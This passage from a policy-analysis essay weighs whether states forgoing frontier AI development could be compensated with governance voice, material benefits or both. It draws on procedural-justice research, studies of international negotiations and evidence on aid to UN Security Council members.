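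Trager and colleagues' approach avoids the budget problem because access to a market requires no public spending. It still requires each participating state to pass legislation, which would be difficult. But legislation would make the benefit more believable, because a later government would have to change the law to take it away.

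## The view that voice is worth what it controls

A third view holds that voice and material benefits are what economists call complements, meaning that each is worth more when combined with the other. The first two views treat them as separate goods whose values a government adds together. On the third view, a vote matters when the voters have something to allocate, such as chips, money or permission to train a model. Chips and money are worth more to a recipient that helps decide the terms, because the supplier then can't change those terms alone. If this view is right, a leading AI state that offers only voice or only benefits will get less restraint than it would by combining them.

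### Voice and access

In *Voice and Access in AI*, Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024) look for ways to give more voice and access to what they call the Global AI Majority. They mean the people of countries mainly in Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia and parts of Eastern Europe, who have little part in developing or governing AI. They recommend widening access through better internet connections, national data infrastructure and AI education, and strengthening voice by building up the regional bodies that speak for these countries.

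They also take seriously the leading states' reasons for restricting AI, which has both civilian and military uses. They propose combining aligned interests between the two sides, institutions in which more countries take part, and "safety assurance", meaning mechanisms that let access grow while meeting security concerns. In a bargain over restraint, safety assurance would probably mean inspections, and a state may accept inspectors more readily if it has a say in what they look for.

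These remedies would not compensate every state that forgoes frontier AI. France already has fast internet and good universities, so most of them offer it nothing. Regional bodies could matter more, because states that vote together are more likely to change a decision. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a common declaration on AI in April 2025, along with a proposed fund of $60 billion. In a body where every member of the United Nations had one vote, those 49 states would hold about a quarter of the votes.

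Okolo and Raji argue that economic power and power over governance reinforce each other, because the countries with the most resources write the rules and the rules help them keep their lead. They conclude that countries need to help originate agreements, since an invitation to sign a finished text changes little. But even helping to draft an agreement may not be enough. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, and by July 2025 none of them had signed it. The convention deals with human rights and offers no chips or money, so this is what the third view would predict. It is weak evidence, though, because governments often take years to sign a treaty for reasons unrelated to what it offers.

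### What there is to vote on

A promise to share the benefits of AI leaves most of the important decisions open. Dennis and colleagues list several unsettled questions, such as whether every state should get an equal share, whether shares should follow population, and whether the least developed countries should get more or get it sooner. The choice of formula can matter more to a state than the size of the fund. Suppose a fund pays out $10 billion a year to 100 states. With equal shares, each gets $100 million. If shares follow population, a state with 0.1 per cent of the members' total population gets $10 million. That state would gain more from winning a vote for equal shares than from a fivefold increase in the fund with shares based on population.

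Shared computing power raises the same problem. In *Compute as Power*, Connerly (2026) describes a Duke University meeting where panellists proposed that countries pool their compute. Such a pool would need rules on who may join, what each member contributes, who gets machine time when there isn't enough, and how members settle disputes. Without clear rules, the largest contributors could decide these matters themselves, and the smaller ones would have replaced their existing dependency with dependence on those contributors.

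Even the choice of institution can determine who has a say. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. The World Bank gives more votes to larger shareholders, while the UN General Assembly gives each country one. A poor country offered a vote on the fund would therefore need to know which institution will house it to judge what the vote is worth.

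Access to frontier AI can also make a vote more useful. Connerly notes that governments without affordable compute cannot test or audit AI systems. A council member from such a country would have to vote on the training threshold using evidence supplied by the states it was meant to check, and would have little basis for disagreeing with anyone. Monitored access to a frontier model, with enough compute to run independent tests, would therefore make the member's seat more valuable, as well as being useful in itself.

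### Benefits as a means of control

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that benefits will make recipients more independent. They compare AI benefit-sharing to foreign aid, which powerful states use to compete for influence, and expect the United States and China to use benefit-sharing the same way. Recipients would then have to choose a supplier and find it hard to leave. Past agreements give some reason for this worry. Poorer countries have provided genetic resources to researchers in richer ones, and despite several international agreements they have usually not received a fair return in products such as those used against pandemics.

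Dennis and colleagues similarly point out that a supplier could use the benefits to coerce a recipient into policies against its interests. They observe that this looks like a defect to anyone who wants recipients to be self-reliant but may look like an advantage to the supplier. If a leading state that wants restraint can withdraw access from a state that starts a forbidden training run, the benefit both compensates the other state for its promise and helps to enforce it. But the supplier could use the same power in a dispute over trade or military bases.

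Safety rules may widen this discretion. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, bases its proposal on three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The third pillar limits the second, so somebody has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to transfer. If the supplier decides alone, it can always find a safety reason to hold something back, and a recipient can't easily tell a real reason from a pretext. Deciding jointly would make the promise of technology more believable, but it would somewhat slow the response when the danger is real.

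Bargaining power and law can also protect a benefit without a seat. Wiaterek and Snoeij put more weight on bargaining power, and suggest that India could use its market to demand AI on its own terms, since it was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. A government with that much leverage may get good terms without a vote. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) calls for the G7 to establish enforceable guarantees of access to compute, data, models and platforms. If a court or an automatic penalty enforced these guarantees, recipients would need a vote less. But a small country has little leverage, and the G7 governments would be promising to enforce the guarantees against themselves.

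### Four packages

A leading state could offer a forgoing state neither kind of compensation, voice alone, benefits alone, or both.

Most countries now have neither. PATH notes in *What the AI report gets right—and what should alarm you* that of the 118 countries that had joined none of the seven governance initiatives mentioned earlier, 48 are in Africa and 44 in the Asia-Pacific region. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, Adan warns that excluding these countries now could make them harder to win over later, when cheaper AI makes their cooperation necessary. She blames exclusion for much of the mistrust that met two earlier agreements led by rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement.

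The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance offers governments little besides a voice. It has no chips or money to distribute, and a commentary in Tech Policy Press warns that it could end up "widely attended, diplomatically discussed and generally ignored in substance". A subscription to an American model provides a material benefit but no voice, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026.

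Some proposals combine voice with material benefits. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a single international body that would develop advanced AI, let member states influence its direction and build benefit-sharing into its structure. According to the paper, countries would join for the economic benefits and added safety even without access to the body's internal research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would offer membership and access to safe technology to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. How much voice members had would depend on whether they could vote on who gets the technology.

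The condition for acceptance used earlier can show when both together are worth more than the sum of the parts. Let a₀ be the share of material benefits that a state expects to receive without a vote on them, and a₁ the share it expects with one. Let V₀ be the worth of decisions that the body would take anyway, such as setting the training threshold. Let V₁ be the worth of decisions that exist only because there are benefits to allocate, such as the choice of a formula that gives the state more than the minimum promised. The four packages are then worth:

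- neither: 0
- voice only: b·(p·V₀ + S)
- benefits only: a₀·M
- both: a₁·M + b·(p·(V₀ + V₁) + S)

The last exceeds the sum of the second and third by

(a₁ − a₀)·M + b·p·V₁

The first term is the gain from a more dependable promise, and the second is the gain from having more to vote on. With the invented figures for the state with a serious AI programme, suppose that a vote raises the share the state expects from 0.6 to 0.8 and that V₁ is $25 billion.

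| Package | Material benefits | Voice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voice only | 0 | 0.8 × (0.1 × 50 + 5) = 8 | 8 |
| Benefits only | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Both | 0.8 × 40 = 32 | 0.8 × (0.1 × 75 + 5) = 10 | 42 |

The state needs 40, so it accepts only the last package. The values of voice alone and benefits alone add up to 32, and the package combining them is worth 10 more. Of that 10, 8 comes from the more dependable promise and only 2 from the additional decisions.

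The extra value depends on which body the seat is on. If the council sets the training threshold but the supplier alone controls access to its models, the vote does not strengthen the promise or create new decisions, so the total is again 32 and the state refuses. The combination can even be worth less than the sum of its parts. A state that fears losing access may vote as its supplier wishes, and if this halves its chance of changing decisions to its own advantage, the total falls to 30.

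Most of the safety that a vote adds to a promise would come from the voting rule rather than from the member's one-in-ten chance of changing a decision. If suspending a member's access needed two-thirds of the votes, the supplier would have to persuade many other members, who would have their own reasons to resist arbitrary cut-offs. A state could have this protection without ever casting the deciding vote, or perhaps without a seat. But no such rule physically stops a supplier. The United States could order its companies to suspend access whatever the council decided, as long as the models ran on those companies' machines. The increase from 0.6 to 0.8 is therefore generous unless the body itself holds the benefit, such as money already paid into a fund or a data centre in a third country.

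### Advisory seats as a test

If voice is worth only what it controls, S (the worth of standing and fair treatment in themselves) is zero. The combined package in the example is then worth 38 instead of 42, and the state refuses. An advisory seat should also be worth almost nothing, because it barely changes any decision. Yet governments seem to care about such seats. Cameroon and Ghana took theirs on the Council of Europe's AI committee even though they had missed its main decision.

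A larger case is the UN's scientific panel on AI, which assesses the technology's effects but makes no rules. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint its 40 members, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the UN. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote and repeated the bloc's demand for a fair part in shaping AI governance. The membership was meant to be geographically balanced, IISD reported, and the countries represented included Saint Kitts and Nevis and the United States, which had two members.

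The demand for seats on the UN's AI scientific panel is only weak evidence of competition between states. The more than 2,600 candidates for its 40 places answered an open call, as CADE's *UN chief submits list of experts for new global AI scientific panel* explains, so their number reveals little about what governments wanted. The members also serve in a personal capacity and are not supposed to take instructions from their countries. And the 117 governments that voted for the panel gave up almost nothing by doing so, so they may want a seat even if it is worth very little.

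An American diplomat called the panel an overreach and said that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies", Newsday reported. A purely advisory panel takes no authority from anyone, so the diplomat presumably feared what might follow. Supporters may have hoped for the same thing. Scientific advice can shape later rules, and a country that is involved early may find it easier to get a seat when there is something to allocate.

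This explanation saves the third view, but it could explain away almost any interest in a powerless seat. A fairer test would be whether governments give up something valuable, such as money or market access, for a seat that is unlikely ever to control anything. If they do, S is greater than zero and the first view is at least partly right.

### Where the three views part

The three views disagree about whether governments respond to fair procedures as individuals do, which only the first view requires. They also disagree about how much money seats, such as those on the World Bank's board, have been worth, and whether influence over technical standards has earned enough to make up for lost industry. Another dispute is whether rising powers have accepted limits on their strength in return for rank, which would be hard to explain if only material benefits or control mattered. Even a valuable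 seat is poor compensation if leading states don't mean the offer, if recipients don't believe it, or if the seat loses its influence once power shifts. Past bargains that offered both voice and material benefits, such as the Montreal Protocol with its fund, may show whether voice replaced some of the payment, added nothing to it, or made it worth more. The last question is what governments now ask for in talks about AI, and whether anyone is offering it.

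## Does the fair-process effect hold for states?

A fair say can replace much of the material compensation only if governments value fair treatment in itself, apart from what it helps them win. This value is S in the earlier condition for acceptance. Psychologists have good evidence that individuals have something like it. In what they call the fair-process effect, people accept an outcome more readily when they judge the procedure fair. There is much less evidence on governments, and hardly any of it measures what a government would give up for a fairer procedure.

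### Experiments on individuals

In experiments that John Thibaut and Laurens Walker published in 1975, students played a business game and then faced an accusation of spying on a rival firm. In some hearings each side had its own advocate, while in others a single investigator gathered the evidence for the judge. Students thought the hearings with advocates were fairer, even when they lost.

Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control, the chance to present evidence before a decision, from decision control, a say in the decision itself (described in Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996, *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*). A hearing gives a state only process control, while a vote gives it some decision control. Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted process control mainly because it helped them get better outcomes. If that were the only reason, a hearing would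 be valuable only for its effect on the outcome, and S would be zero.

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990. Students had to draw up class schedules, and the experimenter set a target for how many. Some students could comment before the experimenter settled the target, some could comment only after hearing that it was final, and the rest could not comment at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented too late to change the target still thought the procedure fairer than those who could not comment did. This is some evidence that S is positive for people. It may also explain why Cameroon and Ghana took up their late observer seats at the Council of Europe. But the students only rated the procedure, and the experimenter did not ask them to accept a harder target in return for a hearing.

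Giving people a say that changes nothing can also backfire. In experiments on unfair pay in the late 1970s, Robert Folger and other psychologists found that people who had given their opinion and still got a bad deal were sometimes more dissatisfied than people who had never had a say. This happened particularly when they learned that others also thought the deal unfair. Later experiments have produced this "frustration effect" much less often than the fair-process effect. But international bodies may be unusually prone to it, because their members talk to each other and a small state may repeatedly lose votes for years. A government that was pleased with an advisory seat when it signed could therefore come to resent it, and S would turn negative.

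Fair procedure seems to matter most when the outcome is bad. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed results from 45 independent samples, including workers facing layoffs, pay freezes and a smoking ban, and people who had won or lost an arbitration hearing. Most of the studies were American, but the same pattern appeared in Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands. In an experiment by Jerald Greenberg, participants did a clerical task for fair or unfair pay and then had a chance to steal money. They stole the most when the pay was unfair and the experimenter had judged their work by a poor method or treated them insensitively.

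The scores below are invented, and show the pattern as satisfaction out of ten.

| | Unfair procedure | Fair procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome | 2 | 5 |
| Good outcome | 6 | 7 |

A fair procedure adds three points when the outcome is bad but only one when it is good. A better outcome adds four points under an unfair procedure but only two under a fair one. Fair procedure and good outcomes are substitutes here, because each adds less when the other is present. If governments reacted the same way, voice would add the most for the states that received the least money, as the first view predicts. The third view instead predicts that voice and benefits are each worth more when combined.

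There are three reasons to treat this evidence with caution. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average effect, because the studies measured such different reactions. They also tabulated only studies that found a significant interaction between procedure and outcome on at least one main measure, so the table does not show how often researchers looked for the pattern without finding it. Finally, unlike a forgoing state, which can turn an offer down, most of the workers had no choice about the outcome, because their employers had already decided on the layoffs or pay freezes.

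Brockner and Wiesenfeld summarise earlier research finding that outcomes matter more than procedures for how satisfied people are with a decision, while procedures matter more for what people think of the institution that made it. A government might similarly respect an AI council and still find the compensation too low.

### How much a better procedure changes

Many studies of procedural justice, including surveys about a large land-use dispute, find that people who think a procedure was fair are more willing to accept the decision. But a leading AI state can offer only the procedure. It cannot directly make others believe the procedure is fair, and that belief also depends on who wins.

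Political scientists in Sweden ran 28 experiments to separate these influences. In nine of them, they gave each school class an average of about $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. After a discussion, the class decided by a method the researchers had chosen at random, such as a direct vote or a decision by representatives. In most of the others, participants read about a decision that would affect them, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools, and learned who had made it and what they had decided.

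The analysis has four parts. A is the effect of the procedure on judged fairness, and B is the effect of judged fairness on acceptance. C is the effect of a favourable outcome on judged fairness, and D is its direct effect on acceptance. The total effects on acceptance are then

procedure: A·B

outcome: D + C·B

Suppose that A and C are both 0.2, B is 0.5 and D is 0.1. The procedure then raises acceptance by 0.1 and a favourable outcome raises it by 0.2. These figures are invented, but in the Swedish researchers' main experiments, getting the preferred outcome consistently had about twice the effect of the procedure. The link between judged fairness and acceptance can be strong even when a better procedure has a fairly small effect, because the procedure is only one of the things that make people think a decision is fair. A favourable outcome also made people judge the procedure fairer in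 25 of the 27 main experiments.

Fifteen of these experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or elected representatives, which is a large change. Smaller changes often had no effect. Acceptance rarely depended on whether experts or representatives decided, and letting a class discuss the choice before a direct vote did not noticeably change how fair the students thought the vote was. In a final experiment, 1,001 Swedish adults considered a local ban on begging. The outcome had a large effect on acceptance, but the effect of deciding by referendum rather than by council was small and statistically insignificant. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* describes two experiments on the general population in which respondents also found the decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

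These results are evidence that a seat would not make up for a poor offer. They do not give an exchange rate between voice and material benefits, because the stake was a decision about religious symbols rather than a sum of money, and the ratio would vary with the size of the stake. The Swedish researchers also allow that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over many decisions, even if they do little to increase acceptance of any one decision.

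Who runs the procedure may also matter. In *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008) argue from two experiments that people's reactions to an authority from another group depend heavily on whether they expect it to be biased. For most states, a council led by the United States and China would be an outgroup authority. Some would expect it to be biased, so the leading states could not assume that a procedure that works among colleagues would reassure them.

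### Fair procedures in international negotiations

Negotiations between states provide evidence closer to the question. In *Procedures matter*, Albin and Druckman (2014) examined 22 trade negotiations and found that fair procedures went with more effective agreements in both bilateral and multilateral talks. In *Bargaining over Weapons* the two researchers did the same for 20 arms control negotiations, and they later added 20 environmental ones. The results differ by field:

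| Field | Talks between few states | Talks among many states |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | More effective with fair procedures | More effective with fair procedures |
| Arms control | More effective, mostly because of half the cases | No strong effect |
| Environment | Less effective with fair procedures | More effective with fair procedures |

In all three fields, procedural justice means how fairly the parties conduct the talks. In the environmental cases, it covered fair representation, fair treatment, transparency and freedom from coercion. Effectiveness combined how many issues the parties resolved, how long they took, how widely they supported the agreement, how comprehensive it was, and how far it created joint gains instead of dividing a fixed amount. Two coders who did not know the hypotheses scored each negotiation after reading histories of it.

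In the ten large environmental negotiations, each with at least 20 parties, the correlation between procedural justice and effectiveness was about 0.8. Of the four principles, fair representation had the strongest link to effectiveness. This gives some support to the first view, because fair representation is the principle closest to having a seat. Agreements reached with fairer representation resolved more issues, had wider support and took less time.

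Two negotiations illustrate this. In July and August 1986, states negotiated rules on nuclear accidents with the help of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which prepared a draft and kept information flowing. The chairs of three working groups made sure that many states took part and that nobody forced a decision, and the talks quickly produced a consensus. In the 1988–89 negotiations on the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, some countries lacked representation on the sub-committees and industrialised countries dominated. The resulting agreement was vaguer and less comprehensive. But the 1986 talks also began only months after the Chernobyl disaster. The rules they produced mainly required states to warn and help each other, which few had much reason to refuse, whereas a limit on frontier AI would require much more of them.

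The correlations are also uncertain. With ten cases, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.37 to 0.95. The negative correlation for the ten smaller negotiations is even less certain. It is −0.67, with an interval from about −0.92 to −0.01, and appears only after controlling for distributive justice.

The scoring method raises a more serious doubt. Besides recording whether states had seats or could speak, coders judged whether each principle of fairness had helped or hurt the negotiation, and by how much. A coder who knew that the talks had gone well could easily conclude that fair procedures had helped, which would produce a correlation with success even if the procedures had done nothing. The number of parties may also explain part of the result. The climate and law of the sea conferences were the largest and scored lowest on both fairness and effectiveness,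 perhaps because having so many states with conflicting interests made both difficult.

An AI agreement would resemble arms control in its subject and large environmental talks in its number of parties, but the evidence on fair procedures differs between the two. If the subject matters more, fair procedures may add little, because the researchers found no strong effect in multilateral arms control. Governments negotiating over weapons may care more about what their rivals will keep than about how they are treated in the talks.

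Bargaining power may explain some of the difference. In the smaller environmental negotiations, a polluting state often faced a state that suffered from the pollution, and the researchers suggest that formal equality in the talks clashed with the states' unequal bargaining power. If they are right, procedural fairness may not help the United States reach agreements one at a time with states that forgo frontier AI. It would help more at a large conference, where weaker states can combine and a leading state needs their consent more.

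### Fair procedures and fair shares

The same studies offer some evidence on whether fair procedures replace compensation. In the trade cases, bargaining guided more by principles of distributive justice, such as equality, need or compensation, improved agreements only when the parties also observed procedural justice. This supports the third view and is the opposite of Brockner and Wiesenfeld's pattern, in which a good outcome matters most when the procedure is unfair.

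The environmental cases fit neither pattern. Procedural and distributive justice had separate effects on the result, and the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.32. One might expect a negative correlation if negotiators routinely used fair procedures to avoid paying compensation, but no correlation was statistically significant in either direction. However, the coders measured which principles influenced the talks, not how much money changed hands, so they could have missed a modest trade-off between seats and payment.

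Eleven older negotiations show how such a trade-off might be found. In *Procedural Justice, Problem Solving, and Negotiation Outcomes*, Wagner and Druckman (2010) coded declassified American records of these talks from 1938 to 1955. Two were over American use of airfields in Portugal and Saudi Arabia, where a weaker state had something a stronger one wanted. Across all eleven, principles of procedural justice appeared more often when negotiators tried to solve a joint problem than when they mainly traded concessions. Procedural justice was also part of the link between joint problem solving and how many years an agreement lasted without violations.

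This is useful evidence about durability, although there are only eleven cases and the records come from American negotiators, who may have described their own conduct favorably. Wagner and Druckman did not compare what the United States paid for each airfield with how much say the host had over its use. Someone could do so now, but two cases would be too few to settle the matter.

### What officials expect and what citizens want

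A survey experiment avoids some of the problems with historical cases, because the researchers can vary the procedure and leave everything else alone. Tokhi and colleagues invited about 12,000 officials of 35 international organisations to take part in theirs, and 978 answered the main question. Each official read about an invented organisation and said how far member states would comply with its rules. The description varied at random in four ways:

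- All member states could take part in decisions, or a few powerful ones dominated them.
- The organisation could impose economic sanctions on violators, or could only name and shame them.
- It could use its own inspections and other sources, or relied on what states reported about themselves.
- Its staff worked with outside experts, or produced its knowledge alone.

Fair participation raised expected compliance by 0.145 on a scale from −2 to 2, and economic sanctions raised it by 0.170. "Barely comply" is −1 and "comply" is 1, so the effect of fair participation is equivalent to about 7 in 100 officials changing their answer from "barely comply" to "comply", and the effect of sanctions to between 8 and 9. Inspections and outside experts had no clear effect.

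Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.01 to 0.28 for fair participation and 0.03 to 0.31 for sanctions, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. When Tokhi and colleagues left out officials who answered "don't know", the basic estimate for fair participation was significant only at the 10 per cent level, though it was stronger with controls for their backgrounds. All four features together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the answers.

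Even so, officials put a fair say in roughly the same range as economic sanctions, which is notable because they watch governments keep and break rules every day. But they also work for organisations that depend on governments believing in fair participation, and only 8.4 per cent of those invited responded. Their answers are forecasts of other people's behaviour, and nobody has checked them against what states did. Officials of security organisations, whose field is probably closest to an AI limit, were the most pessimistic about compliance in general.

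The experiment compared a fair say with an unfair one, and a heavy penalty with a light one. It also included no material benefits, so it did not compare a fair say with payment.

Citizens may matter because governments have to defend an agreement at home. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Procedure and Performance*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some respondents read a single favourable sentence about an international organisation, for example that it held its meetings in public or that all countries had an equal say. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. In the combined results for seven organisations, each of the six sentences tested raised confidence by 0.24 to 0.42 points.

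The results for single organisations are less favourable to voice. None of the six sentences had a significant effect on confidence in the UN's climate body. For the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial crises, every sentence except the one about an equal say raised confidence, including those that said the Fund's actions were effective or benefited everyone equally. People may have doubted that countries have an equal say, since rich countries have more votes in the Fund. Or some Americans and Germans may have disliked the idea because it would reduce their own countries' influence. An AI council that promised every state the same vote could provoke both reactions.

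Other survey experiments, with samples of 3,000 people in Germany and the United Kingdom, asked about cooperation against cross-border air pollution. They varied how countries reached an agreement and what it would achieve and cost. Both the process and the outcome affected public support. Respondents were also less tolerant of a poor outcome when the process was poor, which resembles what Brockner and Wiesenfeld found in workplaces. A government might therefore find a weak package easier to defend if it could show that it had a real part in the negotiations. That would make signing less politically damaging, and so perhaps reduce the compensation the government needed. But the respondents gave up nothing themselves, and many of them would probably give little attention to the procedures of an AI council.

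### From persons to governments

A state does not feel respected or insulted, though the people who act for it may. Whether the fair-process effect applies to states therefore depends on why it occurs in people. Tokhi and colleagues list three explanations from social psychology, and each corresponds to a different part of the condition for acceptance.

One explanation of the effect is that people like to be heard because it may give them some control over the decision. This applies easily to governments, since it requires only that they have interests. But the value of that control is part of p·V, the chance of changing decisions multiplied by their worth, so it gives no reason to think that S is large.

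Another explanation is that people use the fairness of procedures to judge whether they can trust an authority when they know little else about it. Voice would then work by raising a and b, the shares of the promised benefits and promised voice that a state expects to receive. Governments have diplomats and intelligence services to judge whether a partner is trustworthy, so they should need this shortcut less than students in laboratory experiments do. But nobody can know how a leading state will behave once its AI systems are far more powerful, so a government might reasonably take unfair treatment during the negotiations as a warning about what will come later.

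The remaining explanation is that fair treatment shows people that they are respected members of a group, which raises their self-esteem. S is greater than zero under this explanation, but this is also where the inference from people to states is weakest. A foreign minister may value respect personally, and voters may want it for their country, but a finance ministry that has to replace lost growth has less use for it. How much S is worth to a government therefore depends on who decides and what they are accountable for.

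The people who experience the procedure often don't decide whether to accept the deal. Delegates spend months in the talks, and may come to trust the other side and feel that it treated them well. The cabinet and parliament mostly see only the text. They can reject an agreement that their own delegates think fair, or replace a government that signed it. Outsiders notice an unfair process more easily than a fair one. Wagner and Druckman recall that many participants in the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference blamed its bitter end on a lack of transparency and inclusiveness. The Seattle trade talks of 1999 had also failed partly over procedure.

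The larger gap is that none of these studies measured what a party would ask for in return for giving something up. Like Franck's compliance pull, they mostly concern whether parties adopt and keep fair rules. Historical bargains such as the 1995 extension of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty come closer, because states permanently gave up an option, but they exchanged so much else that the value of voice is hard to isolate.

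### How to measure the price of voice

A better experiment would show officials several hypothetical agreements to forgo frontier AI and ask whether their government should accept each one. The officials would be people who advise on such decisions in foreign, finance and defence ministries, in states with and without a serious AI programme. The agreements would vary at random in how much money and model access they offered, how reliable those benefits were, and whether the state received no voice, a hearing, a vote or a veto.

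For an offer of money (M, in billions of dollars) with or without a vote (v, equal to 1 or 0), researchers could estimate

chance of acceptance = k + m·M + n·v + r·M·v

Here k is the chance of acceptance with neither money nor a vote, m is the effect of each extra billion, n is the effect of a vote alone, and r shows whether money and the vote reinforce each other. If a billion dollars raises the chance of acceptance by 2 percentage points and a vote alone raises it by 10, the vote is worth about $5 billion. Under the first view, n is large compared with m. Under the second, n and r are both close to zero. Under the third, n is small and r is positive, so a vote adds much more to a large offer than to one with no money.

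To measure S, researchers would have to tell some officials that their country's vote could not change any decision that mattered to it. If those officials still accepted less money in exchange for a seat, they would be paying for standing or fair treatment. Researchers could tell other officials that their country would lose most votes, to test whether the frustration effect occurs in governments.

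The main difficulty is finding enough officials. If the effect of voice were as small as in the experiment by Tokhi and colleagues, a comparison of two equal groups would need about 1,750 answers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. At that experiment's response rate, researchers would have to invite almost 21,000 people, which may be more than the number who work on such questions. Asking each official about several offers would considerably reduce the number needed. Officials might also overstate the compensation their state would require in case their answers reached the other side, so the researchers would have to promise anonymity and avoid naming the states that made the offer.

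A laboratory experiment with real money could test whether the fair-process effect carries over from delegates to the governments they represent. Teams would each send one member to negotiate over giving up a profitable option, and the rest, who had not been in the room, would vote on the result. If fair treatment led delegates to accept less compensation but their teams then voted the deals down, the effect would have reached the delegates but not their teams. Neither experiment would show what a state does when its security is at stake. To study that, researchers would need an organisation that assigned seats by lot or fixed rotation, so that they could compare what similar states demanded for the same concession with and without a seat.

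## What seats in international bodies have been worth in money

The United Nations Security Council is fairly close to the kind of organisation such a study would need. Ten of its fifteen members serve for two years and then have to leave, so researchers can compare what a country received before, during and after its term. Members receive more aid and larger loans. These gains measure what others pay the holder of a seat rather than what the holder would give up to get it.

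### Aid to members of the Security Council

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise war. A resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The General Assembly elects the other ten members, mostly from candidates chosen by regional groups.

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, studied American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001 and UN aid from 1960 to 2001. They compared the aid each country received in its years on the Council with the aid it received in other years, allowing for worldwide and regional changes in aid. Comparing members with non-members would have been misleading, because regional powers such as Brazil serve more often and may get more aid anyway.

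On average, a seat on the UN Security Council raised a country's American aid by 59 per cent and its UN aid by 8 per cent, though the first figure is significant only at the 10 per cent level and the second is not significant. Kuziemko and Werker found clearer results when they grouped the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. Members received no extra American aid in the quietest third of years, but in the busiest third their American aid rose by almost 170 per cent and their UN aid by 53 per cent. Countries begin campaigning for seats years ahead, so they could hardly have timed their terms to coincide with a crisis.

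A typical member received an extra $16 million a year in aid from the United States and $1 million from the UN. In important years, the increases were $45 million and $8 million. These figures are roughly what the percentage increases come to for a country receiving the average amount of aid, so a country that normally receives little would gain much less. They are in mid-1990s dollars, and American prices have about doubled since then.

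The 170 per cent increase in important years depends partly on how Kuziemko and Werker treat years in which a country received no American aid. When they leave those years out, the increase falls to about 40 per cent. It is still significant, but with those years left out, members that serve in quiet years seem to lose aid.

The timing of the aid is better evidence that the seat itself brings the money. American aid is at its usual level the year before a country's election to the Security Council, rises in the election year, doubles by the second year of the term, and then falls most of the way back. If the seat had merely drawn attention to the country's poverty, or if the country had been gaining influence generally, the extra aid should have lasted longer. Kuziemko and Werker conclude that the United States was buying votes. The extra UN aid came mainly from the children's fund, UNICEF,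 whose directors were all American throughout the period.

Elected members of the Council have very little formal voting power. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation using the Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often a member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each permanent member has 19.6 per cent of the power, and each elected member has less than 0.2 per cent. For an elected seat, p in the earlier condition for acceptance (the chance that a seat changes a decision) would therefore be close to zero, and the seat would be worth almost nothing apart from standing. Yet the United States paid for these votes, so p·V alone can understate what a seat is worth.

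### Payment for agreeing with the United States

Governments pay for votes that rarely decide the outcome partly because they want more than a bare majority. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. A single elected member can prevent unanimity, and therefore this added support, even if it cannot stop the resolution.

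Dreher and colleagues collected every member's vote on 2,530 proposed resolutions between 1946 and 2015, including resolutions that failed. They compared how much money went to members that always voted with the United States in a given year, members that voted against it at least once, and countries not on the Council. The table gives the change relative to countries not on the Council.

| | Always voted with the United States | Voted against it at least once |
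|---|---|---|
| American aid | +42% | +1% |
| IMF loans | +51% | −20% |
| World Bank loans | +51% | +16% |

All three increases for loyal members are statistically significant, and none of the changes for other members are. The gap between the two groups is significant for American aid and IMF loans, but not for World Bank loans.

A seat therefore brought in money mainly when its holder agreed with the United States. A government cannot sell a vote and also use it against the buyer, so on each decision it gets either the worth of voting freely or the payment, whichever is larger. Suppose that voting freely is worth $50 million to a state on one decision and $5 million on another, and that a leading AI state offers $20 million for each vote. The state would keep the first vote and sell the second, for a total of $70 million. Adding the full worth of both votes to both payments would wrongly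 give $95 million.

Some members that voted with the United States may have done so regardless of aid. Dreher and colleagues account for how closely each country agreed with the United States in the General Assembly, but they cannot observe how a member would have voted without the money. Tanzania's American aid rose from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the Council in the 1970s, and it voted for every resolution the United States supported. It may have changed its votes for the aid, or it may have already agreed with those resolutions. Yemen is a clearer case of pressure, and it shows that a country with a seat can lose material benefits it already had: it lost American aid after refusing to support the use of force against Iraq.

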